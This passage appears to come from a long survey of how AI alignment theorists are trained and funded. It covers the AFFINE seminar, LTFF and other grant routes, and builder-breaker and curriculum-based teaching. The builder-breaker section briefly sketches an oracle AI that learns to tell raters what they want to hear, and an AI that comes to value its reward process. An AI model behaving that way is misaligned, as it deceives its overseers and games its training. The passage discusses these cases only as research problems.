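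A short event also can't provide the repeated criticism that a theorist's ideas need. A speaker at ILIAD may hear a fatal objection and have no one to show the repaired version to after the conference. Dovetail estimates that onboarding takes six weeks or more, so even the Intensive covers only part of it. The conferences work best for people who have supervision or collaborators elsewhere, or who use the week to find them.

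Costs per person are hard to compare because neither the Prague school nor the conferences publish budgets, and attendees may bear much of the cost themselves through fares and lost working time. The nearby rationality camp charged €600 for six and a half days in 2019, a rough guide to the cost of food, lodging and a programme in the Czech countryside. Flights to California could easily cost more than that.

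The figures for Iliad's longer programmes are firmer. Each Intensive student receives $5,000 for travel and housing, which comes to $80,000 for the 16 people in the April cohort. Fellows receive $6,000 a month, or about $18,000 each over three months. These sums exclude teachers, offices and meals. Even so, one fellow costs more than three Intensive students and far more than an AI Safety Camp participant, whose total cost is $600 to $3,000. Dovetail paid its first fellows an average of $6,000, but the work was part-time and most of them did it from home.

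## AFFINE: a month of theory with no required output

AFFINE was a residential seminar on alignment theory whose participants did not have to produce any results. Thirty people stayed at Hostačov, a chateau in the Czech countryside, from 28 April to 28 May 2026. The organisers told them not to work on anything they could make significant headway on in a month. Iliad's Intensive, by contrast, had a new subject and a set of exercises every weekday.

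### The budget and the fellowship that was meant to follow

Mateusz Bagiński, a former PIBBSS fellow who had moved from cognitive science into agent foundations, created the seminar. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) put the cost of the month at $179,520, and by 16 February a private funder had agreed to cover it. If the organisers kept to that budget, each of the thirty places cost just under $6,000, including food, lodging and staff.

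Bagiński and his colleagues had wanted $1,616,120, which would also have supported the ten or so most promising participants for another eleven months. Excluding the seminar's share, that is about $144,000 per fellow, or $13,000 a month, including any staff and housing. They published an estimate that the seminar alone would achieve 44% as much as the full programme, and that the seminar with a minimal fellowship, for about $240,000 in all, would achieve 70% as much. A reader asked how so little extra money could add so much. Another organiser, who goes by plex, replied that it would pay for three to seven people on very small stipends at a residence for alignment researchers in Blackpool. He conceded that the estimate overstated what the smaller budgets would achieve.

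Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, urged donors to pay for at least the minimal fellowship. He thought learning to approach the problem probably takes several years, so what people gained in a month might go to waste without further support.

Abram Demski, Richard Ngo, Kaarel Hänni, Lucius Bushnaq and Linda Linsefors also wrote in favour of the proposal. They know the field well, but they were not disinterested reviewers, since all five later appeared on the seminar's list of 19 mentors. Linsefors had endorsed the plan after a call with plex but was less excited by the written version, which put participants into fixed groups of three to five. Plex agreed that people who were there to learn from one another should keep changing partners.

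AFFINE offered the places free, with some money for travel, and particularly wanted people who had not yet studied alignment in depth. It extended the application deadline by two weeks, to 22 March. Enough people then applied for the organisers to add an online wing, where participants could follow the main talks and join discussions for five to ten hours a week.

### The case against early results

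In their retrospective, the organisers argue that nobody has yet stated the core problems of alignment in satisfactory terms. They call the field "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian Thomas Kuhn, because it has no shared framework. In Kuhn's account, a mature science has one, and most of its practitioners do "normal science", which means solving problems within that framework. Most training programmes last a few months and need something to show for it. According to AFFINE, the only predictable way to get a result that quickly is to accept an existing framing of the problem too early and do normal science inside it. Newcomers who might have done foundational work end up working on easier and less important questions.

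Dovetail's record supports the first half of this argument, since its quickest paper, by Santiago Cifuentes, extended a theorem others had already proved. The second half is harder to support because it depends on the same newcomers finding better framings if left alone, and Refine, which told its participants to look for new agendas, produced at most one. People also give up framings, as Demski did when he turned away from classical decision theory after years of work in the field.

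Bushnaq backed the seminar for a more modest reason. He often got the sense that recent MATS graduates had not heard even the basic case for why alignment might be hard. A month of study could correct that even if no one found a new framework.

### Tutoring by app

The organisers did not want to rely on mentors, partly because there are too few good ones and partly because they thought having a mentor discourages initiative. Two mentors, Jonas Hallgren and Noa Hölzer (known as Ouro, from Tamsin Leake's organisation Orthogonal), were due to stay for the whole month. Others visited or spoke remotely.

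Participants did most of the teaching. Each chose a topic from a list, read about it, discussed it with others and then tried to teach it. An app collected reading material and let participants mark the topics they were willing to explain, so someone who wanted to understand geometric rationality, for example, could find a tutor and arrange a session for the next day. Thirty participants can hold fifteen private tutorials at a time, far more than the two that two resident mentors can hold. Explaining a topic also makes the tutor reorganise what they know, which the organisers considered one of the most valuable activities of the month.

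This method's weakness is that a beginner can't easily tell when another beginner has explained something wrongly. In most subjects an exercise or experiment would expose the mistake, but even experts get little feedback on the topics at AFFINE. The visiting mentors must have caught some errors, though fewer than a supervisor who reads one person's work every week would have.

Johannes C. Mayer, an AI Safety Camp research lead, had a different worry, that the organisers had no model of the skills involved in alignment research and would therefore fail to teach them. In Mayer's experience, people being taught alignment research seldom seriously attempt the hard part. They find a tractable problem that doesn't matter much, or study linear algebra, which may be difficult but has a clear path. Bagiński answered that the month was mainly for understanding the problem, and that knowing the existing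 ideas helps people see which lines of thought fail and why. He said the organisers would also try hard to teach research skills, but he did not expect most participants to acquire them. Mayer still thought the project was worth running, and became one of the mentors.

### Persuading people to stop producing

At first the participants did not believe that nobody would judge them on output, so they tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted and provide it. Benson-Tilsen had warned that the planned presentations could create pressure to publish, and had suggested giving full credit to someone who presented a basic question they had kept thinking about but not answered.

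One participant, commenting under the retrospective, described a compulsory meeting halfway through the month at which the organisers told everyone to stop, because they were putting far too much effort into legible output and too little into alignment. The participant was impressed and had never heard of another event doing this. AFFINE reports that plainly stating the goal worked better than trying to design the right incentives. Its evidence is the number of whiteboards that people filled and refilled when they could have been reading or writing papers. The organisers admit they cannot measure how freely anyone was thinking. Full whiteboards are weak evidence of free thinking, since people solving textbook exercises would fill them too.

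Several participants turned out not to want research careers. They worked, or hoped to work, in governance or public communication. The organisers at first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar, but changed their minds when these participants said AFFINE had been much more useful than governance events. Someone who advises officials may well benefit from knowing which arguments for AI risk would survive the next technical advance. Future seminars will include such people on purpose.

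### Ratings after a month

A month after the seminar, participants gave an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it. They rated its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, its long-term effect on their productivity at 8, and its effect on their mental state at 8.1. On average, they were still in touch with 7.3 people from the seminar and had carried out most of the plans they made there. The narrative retrospective reports these averages but not the number of respondents.

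The ratings show that participants liked the seminar, and still liked it after returning to ordinary life, when some of the initial enthusiasm should have worn off. They are weaker evidence of its effect on research. An 8.6 for effect on someone's model of the problem means that person thought their model had changed a lot, but a confident mistake would produce the same score as a real insight. The productivity rating is partly a forecast, because nobody can observe a long-term effect after four weeks. Participants may also have given higher ratings because they had just spent a month in a chateau at someone else's expense, with people they liked.

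The number of contacts is more informative because it describes something people did. If all 7.3 were fellow participants, each person was still in touch with, on average, a quarter of the other 29. That is a good result for a seminar meant to form a network, and the organisers could ask again in a year.

AFFINE says that "the numbers don't matter", but adds that they are really good. By the organisers' argument, a seminar meant to encourage slow and illegible thinking should not be expected to have convincing figures after a month. This also leaves a donor who doubts the approach with almost nothing to check.

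### The second seminar

The organisers say they "messed up a bunch". The first seminar lacked a clear mission statement, which may be why participants spent so long guessing at one. The timetable had planned talks and workshops on four days of the week and sessions run by participants on two, which was still too much. Next time they want to begin with the hard problems and the obvious gaps in current models, then leave most of the time free. Each fellow would have a particular mentor for open-ended guidance. Workshops would teach research skills such as "builder-breaker", in which one person proposes a solution, another looks for a case where it fails, and the first tries to repair it. The organisers also want the app to match people by their own ideas instead of by the articles they have read.

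In the summer of 2026, AFFINE scheduled a second seminar for January. Bagiński, Hölzer and Julia Persson asked for two months' pay at the minimum wage to prepare it, and were discussing a collaboration with PIBBSS. The eleven-month fellowship had not followed the first seminar as planned, and they wrote that they would still like to start one. On 2 December, AFFINE's Manifund account showed a single donation of $10,000 for preparing events, under 6 per cent of the first seminar's budget. AFFINE had received it about five months earlier and since withdrawn it. The first seminar's funding did not pass through this account, so the second may also have money from elsewhere. The organisers estimate that the first seminar has so far delivered less than half of what they set out to do.

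### Whether AI makes framing the skill to teach

The organisers also note that models are getting very good at research problems with a precise statement and a reliable way to check the answer. Framing a confusing problem has neither, so they expect AI to improve at it more slowly. They think developers will probably hand much of alignment research to AI anyway, and that progress will then depend on people who understand the problem well enough to ask the right questions and judge the answers. They therefore want AFFINE to train people to do this.

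The first step is right. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, receive a score and try again. For each test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

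closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five tests, so they could not neglect any one test. With two tests, a method that closed 64 per cent of the gap on one and 1 per cent on the other would score only 8 per cent.

For seven of the faults, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. In a second comparison, thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than thirty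 in which the agents chose their own direction.

But people had already decided which faults mattered and which tests would count as evidence that they were fixed. The choice of tests mattered because when agents worked on one test alone, the improvement did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. They also note that agents have nothing to optimise when no test exists for a failure. Vanessa Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak divided their work on regret bounds with GPT-6 Astra in a similar way.

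The evidence that models are poor judges of research is more limited. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Most other models did about as well as chance. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

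People found the task hard too. Ten researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of colleagues outside the pair only 53 per cent of the time. After discussion the figure reached 68 per cent, but only for judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues built the test from judgements of that kind in which the two scores also differed by at least two points out of five, so the 77 per cent describes how people did on the clearest cases. In the comments under *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no chance to discuss the proposals. One of the researchers agreed that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of people who have discussed them.

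Part of the gap may also be easy to close. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall average of 60 per cent implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right, far fewer than it would have by guessing. In those pairs both proposals answered the same question, and models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues think future models could match people. Their proposals were all for experiments, so the test doesn't directly measure judgement about theory, and choosing between two finished proposals is very different from finding a new way to state a problem.

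*IdeaTaste* (2026) also complicates AFFINE's expectation that AI models will struggle to find a research direction. It compares more than 90,000 proposals that six models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches, so their main difficulty was turning a direction into a workable plan. However, these fields had a literature to follow, and AFFINE complains that the alignment literature points in the wrong direction. Expert reviewers also gave the lowest marks to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the models were weak at producing original ideas.

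AFFINE's point about checking has better support. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), argues that handing alignment research to AI could fail even if no system sabotages it. Many of the tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so people and AI agents could miss the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that the next system is safe. Somebody has to be able to notice such errors, and a person trained only to run experiments within one framework may not question it.

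It is unclear whether a month at Hostačov teaches this. The participants spent much of their time learning existing ideas and explaining them to each other. AI models can already explain many such ideas, and Iliad's organisers count on them to do so. Peer tutoring may still benefit the tutor, but AFFINE has no evidence yet that it makes people better at finding new framings or spotting bad ones. If Benson-Tilsen is right that people need several years to learn to approach the problem, those who started in 2026 will be most useful only if models are still poor at framing when they finish.

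## Individual grants as the alternative to a programme

AFFINE's planned eleven-month fellowship did not follow its first seminar, so participants who wanted to continue with theory full-time needed a job, another programme or a grant. For years, the LTFF was the obvious place to apply for a grant. It made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total, between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, according to Lundin (2026) in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average grant was about $42,000.

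### How the LTFF chose whom to pay

An early call for applications, *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday*, invited projects that needed about $10,000 to $100,000, such as spending a few months on an open problem in alignment and writing a few blog posts. John Wentworth, who had received several grants from the Long Term Future Fund, wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) that an application took him about a day and a decision usually came in about a month. But before applying, a newcomer had to read earlier work, choose a problem and publish a case for working on it. Wentworth guessed that this would take someone with his background a few months, normally without pay.

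According to Wentworth, Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought successful applicants usually had one of three things. Some had a reference from someone the managers trusted. Others had published work, such as forum posts, showing that they understood the problem and had a serious strategy. A few showed this in the application alone. Wentworth recommended publishing as the main path for newcomers. Habryka wished applicants would write as if they were explaining their plans in an email.

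The LTFF's managers voted on applications. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explain in the fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024 that it leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited about it and the others were neutral. They thought this would find more of the rare big successes than choosing projects that everyone mildly liked. The policy helped theorists, whose work might interest only one manager.

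In November 2019 Wentworth and Daniel Demski each received $30,000 for research related to agent foundations. Demski planned to finish a paper, begun at a MIRI summer programme, that derived an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences, and hoped to show that the derivation needed fewer axioms than usual. The paper relied on the complete class theorem, which says roughly that an agent whose choices cannot be improved in every possible world acts as if it had assigned probabilities to those worlds. Suppose an agent can choose payoffs of 3 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 3 in two possible worlds. If it chooses 2 and 2, it acts as if the first world had a probability between one-third and two-thirds. If 1 and 1 were also available, no probabilities could justify choosing it, because 2 and 2 is better in both worlds.

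Habryka (2019) justified the grant by citing researchers' excitement about Demski's ideas and recommendations from people at MIRI, reasons that had little to do with this argument. Wentworth's grant rested on similar testimonials and on top researchers' comments on his forum posts. Both men had attended MIRI's summer fellows programme, so even these grants for independent work depended partly on a programme where established researchers could get to know newcomers. MATS later served a similar purpose. At least sixteen of the grants that Zhang and colleagues list paid people to work at MATS or to continue that work afterwards.

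### Pay, length and renewal

In early 2024, Arb Research estimated from the LTFF's database that it cost about $53,000 a year to support someone who was "upskilling", or studying to become a researcher, and about $80,000 a year to support a working researcher. These averages conceal large differences between individual grants, as a selection from Zhang and colleagues' list shows:

| Grantee | Work | Grant | Months | Annual rate |
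|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| John Wentworth | Theory of natural abstractions | $200,000 | 12 | $200,000 |
| Nathaniel Monson | Retraining for alignment research | $70,000 | 6 | $140,000 |
| Samuel Brown | Value lock-in and paternalism | $82,298 | 12 | $82,298 |
| Zachary Furman | Singular learning theory | $40,000 | 6 | $80,000 |
| Keith Wynroe | Further training in interpretability | $22,395 | 5 | about $54,000 |
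| Codruta Lugoj | Learning research engineering | $7,537 | 4 | about $23,000 |

The LTFF paid 141 grants in those eleven months, averaging about $38,000. At least four were for mathematical theory about agents or optimisation. Together they came to about $280,000, or 5 per cent of the money, and most of that went to Wentworth. Another of these grants paid Cole Wyeth $50,000 for a year of a doctorate on extending AIXI to agents that reason about themselves. Tuition took about two-thirds of it, but Wyeth also got a supervisor, Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI.

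Grantees generally proposed their own output, such as a paper, a piece of software or a series of posts. Bart Bussmann, who received $9,057 to spend two months testing whether he was suited to alignment research, promised to write a reflection on the experience. Some grantees also sent progress reports. The LTFF could renew its support, and it gave the interpretability researcher Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years.

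Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) became harder to get. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the LTFF accepted 37.4 per cent of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, with a median response time of 29 days. Over the next eleven months it accepted 19.3 per cent. By 2025 it was running grant rounds with set dates and offering a fast track with a lower chance of success, according to *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*.

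### Researchers who lived on grants

Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and tried several things before settling on alignment. His first grant paid for work on abstraction, the question of when a simple description of a system can replace a detailed one, as temperature can replace a list of the speeds of molecules in a gas. The series *Abstraction 2020* collects the resulting posts. By 2021 he was earning about $90,000 a year and setting his own research agenda. The $200,000 grant came in January 2024, and the next year SFF recommended $258,000 for his research.

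After six years, Wentworth's ideas had reached other researchers, including Alfred Harwood at Dovetail and the organisers of the Prague summer school. Few newcomers could have expected the same support. Wentworth had an unusually strong technical background, and one early success made later applications easier.

Vanessa Kosoy started alignment research in her free time while working in the software industry. She told Petillo that her posts on LessWrong led to invitations to workshops and then to pay from MIRI. LTFF support later let her work on the learning-theoretic agenda full-time. CORAL followed about a decade after she began.

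In October 2023 the LTFF paid Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas $14,880 each for research they had already done on Goodhart's problem with heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. When errors follow the same bell curve as true values, half of a high score reflects true value on average. The result is different if true values follow a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of one, and the chance of an independent error larger than x is 1/x² for every x above 1. Actions that score above 20 then have an average true value of only about 0.1, and those that score above 100 average about 0.02. Nearly all of these high scores come from large errors, so searching harder for high scores eventually lowers the average true value of the actions found.

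Paying for research after it is done lets a funder judge the result instead of a plan, but the researcher needs other income in the meantime and may never be paid. Two months later the LTFF gave Kwa $75,000 in advance for six months of work, mostly on understanding and controlling neural networks.

### Freedom and its price

Wentworth argued that independence suits alignment because researchers have not yet found the right way to think about the problem. Someone on a grant can try a new approach without persuading a senior researcher to adopt it. This was also the reasoning behind Refine, but a grant does not require anyone to organise a cohort, rent a house or run a timetable. A year's support at Arb's rate cost $80,000, while AFFINE wanted $144,000 per person for its eleven-month fellowship, though that figure may have included staff and housing.

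A grant can also, in principle, be as short or long as the work requires, but most researchers on the LTFF's list received funding for between three months and a year. If a newcomer needs three months to learn the background, as Alex Altair found at Dovetail, a six-month grant leaves three for research. The grantee must use part of that time to produce something that will persuade a funder to continue.

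Feedback is also scarce. Wentworth warned that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, though they are more likely to answer a direct request. He advised newcomers to explain their reasoning at length and give plenty of examples, because readers might not share their assumptions or mathematical background. This is good advice, but it means someone working alone must also be good at attracting readers.

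The LTFF's managers recognised that independent research can be hard on people. They funded Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford partly because they thought universities tend to offer more social support and better protection for mental health. In a discussion of policy work under Zhang and colleagues' report, a manager wrote that many applicants would be better off in an existing organisation than working independently. This is harder for theorists to arrange because they have fewer organisations to join.

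Steve Byrnes reduced the financial risk by taking up alignment as a hobby in 2019 and seeking money for full-time work about fifteen months later. In a comment under *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he said that he had therefore had no gap in employment, but that some jobs would leave too little time or energy for the hobby. People with children may also find this approach difficult, and they have more to lose if a grant is not renewed.

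The risk of relying on individual grants became clear in 2023. Wentworth had written in 2021 that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) complained of having too few good projects to fund, but by 2023 the fund was unsure of its future income and put on hold about 40 per cent of the grants that met its standard. In a comment on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one applicant said they had applied in late April, emailed twice over the next four months and heard nothing. A manager apologised for the delay and for missing the emails. An independent researcher in that position cannot tell whether to continue the research or look for a job.

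The managers also sometimes judged work outside their expertise. Linchuan Zhang, the 2024 report's main author, admitted being unable to settle a disagreement about the value of one group's interpretability results, which came from experiments that other researchers could repeat. A proposed definition of agency is even harder to judge, so managers had to rely heavily on other theorists' opinions. Applicants whose ideas are too unusual for those theorists may therefore struggle to get funding, even though the grants are meant to support unusual ideas.

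### Where to apply after the LTFF

Caleb Parikh, who had led the LTFF, gave several reasons for its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). The managers thought they had more valuable things to do, and other funders had become active in AI safety. Some of the grants Parikh most wanted to make, including grants to individuals, were also legally complicated for the fund's parent charity.

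The new Transformative AI Fund has a full-time team and accepts applications at any time, including from individuals. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It started with about $1 million. Lundin, who runs the fund, wants to reply to applicants quickly but had not set a target time when it opened. Full-time staff should be able to answer sooner than the LTFF's mostly part-time managers did, though Parikh doubted that full-time grant-making leaves enough room to develop a deep understanding of a field. Lundin believes the field has many schemes for training people and too few new organisations, so a theorist who wants to think alone for a year may not be the fund's first choice.

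Up to three-quarters of the LTFF's remaining money was to go mainly through a new platform, Lightcone Commons, which Habryka runs. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka expected funders to give $15–25 million in the first round, with another round every three months. The application form has four sections, covering the applicant's work, their plans for the money, the people involved and the practical details (*Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thezvi, 2026).

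Evaluators rank the projects they would support, and funders decide which evaluators to trust. If two funders choose the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has $1 million and would give a theorist up to $100,000, while the other has $3 million and would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 one to three, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. The theorist receives $150,000 in total, $25,000 from the first funder and $125,000 from the second. The funders pay fees of up to 5 per cent on top.

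No funder or evaluator can block a grant that another wants to make, and evaluators can stick to subjects they know. A theorist therefore needs only one evaluator who understands the work and whom a funder trusts. Much of the money still comes from familiar sources, since Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among the biggest funders in the first round. Recommendations come two months after each deadline, so someone who just missed the August deadline would wait five months for an answer. Some people have budgets for immediate grants, but Habryka expected few such grants in the first round.

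The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also supports individual theorists through charities. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $230,000 for David Lorell and $202,000 for James Payor, as well as the award to Wentworth. The sums are generous, but the evaluators could probably already judge the recipients by their work. Another possible source of funding for university researchers is the UK's Alignment Project, which made 60 awards from more than 800 applications in its first round, according to UK AISI.

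Manifund is the most public route. Applicants post a project page where anyone can donate. Manifund also gives budgets to "regrantors", who choose projects themselves and publish their reasons. At the scheme's launch, it expected most of these grants to take less than two weeks (*Announcing Manifund Regrants*). By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 each, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant would cover a few months of work for most people.

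The public comments can help with later applications. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* suggests that early comments from Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. But unsuccessful appeals are also public, including Kosoy's request for funding for a third researcher at CORAL, which raised nothing. Theorists are also at a disadvantage compared with projects that have obvious users, such as one of the successes in *Regranting in 2026*, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge that became a standard test for AI models.

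### One person's grant as other people's wages

Grants and programmes often overlap. The LTFF paid for individuals to take part in AI Safety Camp projects, including $6,800 for Guillaume Corlouer to study whether language-model-style networks can learn to search. It also gave $103,822 to PIBBSS, partly for its 2024 fellowship. Altair used a $60,000 grant to pay Dovetail's first fellows, four people who might each have applied for money to work alone but instead worked with a research lead and each other.

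Under this arrangement, the funder does not have to judge every participant, because the grantee selects them. It also makes everyone depend on the same application. If the funder rejects the lead's next request, the fellows lose their pay and their supervisor at the same time. Four people with separate grants would probably not all run out of money at once.

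## Teaching people how to do research, or teaching them one agenda

Researchers on individual grants choose for themselves what to learn first, but in a training programme the organisers choose, and they have done so in two main ways. Some teach general research skills, such as finding the core difficulty of a problem and looking for flaws in proposed solutions, and leave participants to form their own views about what is worth doing. Others teach the mathematics of one research agenda and then give each participant a problem from a list.

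### Building and breaking proposals

The general skill that alignment researchers most often recommend practising is builder-breaker, a game of proposing and attacking solutions, which AFFINE plans to teach. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* takes it from a document on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which explains it through an imaginary dialogue between a Builder and a Breaker. The method is from Paul Christiano, who explains in *My research methodology* that most techniques for preventing severe misalignment depend on facts about what neural networks learn, and that he wants one that works however those facts turn out. The Breaker in the ELK document may therefore use any counterexample, however improbable.

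*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) adapts the game for beginners, for whom it has four steps:

1. Write a paragraph on how people could avoid a catastrophe from very capable AI. The plan can be technical or political, but the writer must believe it has a decent chance of working.
2. Take the part that seems weakest and imagine it in detail. Look for one or two flaws that defeat the plan, and ignore far-fetched ones.
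3. Show the plan to other people, because anyone can devise a plan that they cannot break themselves.
4. Repair the plan and start again, or drop it if it now needs dozens of things to go right.

The worked example begins with an "oracle", an AI system that makes predictions but takes no actions, so it supposedly has no reason to act against people. The Breaker asks what its owners would do with it. If six months later a rival company builds an AI that does act, the safe oracle will not have prevented anything. The Builder therefore proposes training the oracle to judge whether a research project would end in catastrophe and advise on how to persuade the people running it to stop.

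A second round could use a counterexample that Demski considers very important. Suppose people train the oracle by rating its answers. A system that tells the truth will usually get good ratings, but so will one that predicts what the raters want to hear. When the raters are mistaken, only the second system gets a good rating. The Builder now needs a training method that favours the truthful system. This is roughly the problem in the ELK document, so in two rounds a beginner has gone from a vague idea to a recognised open problem.

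Demski advises playing the game on the whole alignment problem before choosing a part of it. Nobody has a detailed plan that fits the field's usual subproblems together, so solving one of them may turn out to be useless. Playing also shows which terms need better definitions, because words such as "agent" and "optimisation" keep coming up in the arguments. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), recommends playing five or ten times as often as one otherwise would. He also recommends starting with complete proposals, since people who study one component can unknowingly push the difficulty into another.

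A commenter on Demski's post objected that players keep assuming each speculative danger is real until they are exploring a tiny, contorted set of solutions. For example, if people reward an AI for approaching diamonds, it might come to value diamonds or the reward process itself. A Breaker will raise the second possibility, and the Builder may devise something elaborate to avoid it. But which one happens depends on what the AI had already learned, and researchers could investigate that by experiment. Demski replied that the Builder is free to make this argument, and that players who get stuck should return to ideas they had set aside. An experienced player can do that, but a beginner is more likely to take a clever objection as final, so the game needs someone present who can recognise a weak objection.

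### Wentworth's exercises and study guide

*MATS Models* describes a fuller course that John Wentworth tested when he mentored at SERI MATS in summer 2022. His participants trained for three weeks. They worked in teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a third person who helped the others explain their ideas and wrote up the results.

In one exercise, a participant reads the abstract of a paper from an unfamiliar field and invents a concrete example after every sentence, while a partner complains that the examples are too vague. Wentworth found that almost no partners complained enough.

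Another exercise turns an intuition into a mathematical conjecture. One person supplies the intuition, and the other asks questions but adds no ideas. In Wentworth's example, a party host who wants ten people in one room on one night has to send them all the same time and place. More generally, a system that steers the world towards a narrow set of outcomes must make its actions consistent with one another. The pair then define each part of this claim formally and "wiggle" the example, changing everything the definitions allow. If a host who invites half the guests for the wrong night still counts as consistent, the definition is wrong.

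The "game tree of alignment" extends builder-breaker to a group. In one document, about fifteen people listed strategies, ways each could fail, possible repairs and ways those could fail. Many of them found it unmanageable. The aim was to find difficulties that recur in many branches, because Wentworth thinks most newcomers waste years on less valuable problems. He points out that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant all arrived by different routes at the same difficulty, which is how to identify the things people care about within an AI's own model of the world, as in the diamond problem. By his account, Christiano got there within months of adopting builder-breaker, after years on approaches Wentworth considers dead ends. This is suggestive, but the three were all experienced researchers, and they work in a small field and can read one another's posts, so they did not reach it independently.

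Wentworth thought he would need about a year, not three weeks, to train people to have skills like his own. Much of the extra time would go on technical study and attempts to solve famous problems. He had spent at least a month on each of several such problems, including the Collatz conjecture and fast matrix multiplication.

Wentworth's *Study Guide* covers the technical side. It recommends a large amount of material from many fields, including mechanics, microeconomics, biology, control theory and information theory, usually in little depth. The reader keeps ten to twenty hard problems in mind and tries each new tool on one of them. Wentworth reasons that if the obviously relevant tools were enough, somebody would already have solved alignment. The amount of study is daunting. Wentworth himself read three textbooks and took four courses to learn linear algebra and its applications well.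 A student could follow the guide for years before finding out whether they can formulate an alignment problem, a skill that mathematical knowledge alone does not provide.

### Learning one agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* has the narrower purpose of preparing readers for her own agenda. It moves from general mathematics and complexity theory to the theory of reinforcement learning, and then to Kosoy's own work. It often specifies which chapters to read, such as the first four of a functional analysis textbook and four parts of a book on bandit problems. Some of the books also appear in Wentworth's guide. Kosoy had been sending the list to people privately, and published it although she had not read every book in full. She still uses it with her MATS scholars.

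*Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* (2024) records the lectures Vanessa Kosoy gave to one MATS cohort. The lectures don't cover infra-Bayesian physicalism or agents that reason about their own thinking, though an older talk covers the latter.

After this preparation, the newcomer works on a problem from Kosoy's list with her advice. *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025) includes examples such as string machines and the conditions under which an agent can learn to follow a decision rule based on credal sets. Kosoy added them after Vinayak Pathak asked to see the projects before spending time on an application. That programme never ran, but Pathak now works with her at CORAL.

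Kosoy had first tried to train people when nobody else was working on her agenda. In *Offer of collaboration and/or mentorship*, she set aside about four hours a week for mentoring, mostly online. She would help people with other interests too, but expected those working on her agenda to benefit most. She might give considerably more time to experienced researchers who could take on an open problem without much guidance.

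### What each model promises

In *The Apprentice Experiment*, Wentworth argues for general training on the grounds that when nobody understands a problem, the obstacle is never a lack of specialist knowledge. If it were, specialists could already solve the problem, so general skills should matter more. This is plausible for a question that many experts have studied without success, but less plausible for the learning-theoretic agenda, where a problem may be open only because so few people have learned the mathematics.

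Wentworth also argues that organisers cannot simply select people who already have all the skills. Suppose one person in ten has each skill, and the skills are independent. Then one person in a thousand has three skills, and one in ten thousand has four. If each skill takes six months to teach, the fourth adds only six months of training. Real skills often go together, so the search is easier than this, but he is right that training becomes more attractive as the list of requirements grows.

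Benson-Tilsen is concerned about deference because he thinks newcomers adopt other people's assumptions without noticing and may then work within them for years. In his view, no list of the important problems exists, so nobody can learn them by reading. He advises mentors to be firm but abstract, like a climbing coach who tells a student to try a wider variety of moves but never says where to put a foot. If he is right, an apprentice who starts from a mentor's list of problems has skipped the most important part of the work. Benson-Tilsen has mentored in several settings but says he does not know how successful he was.

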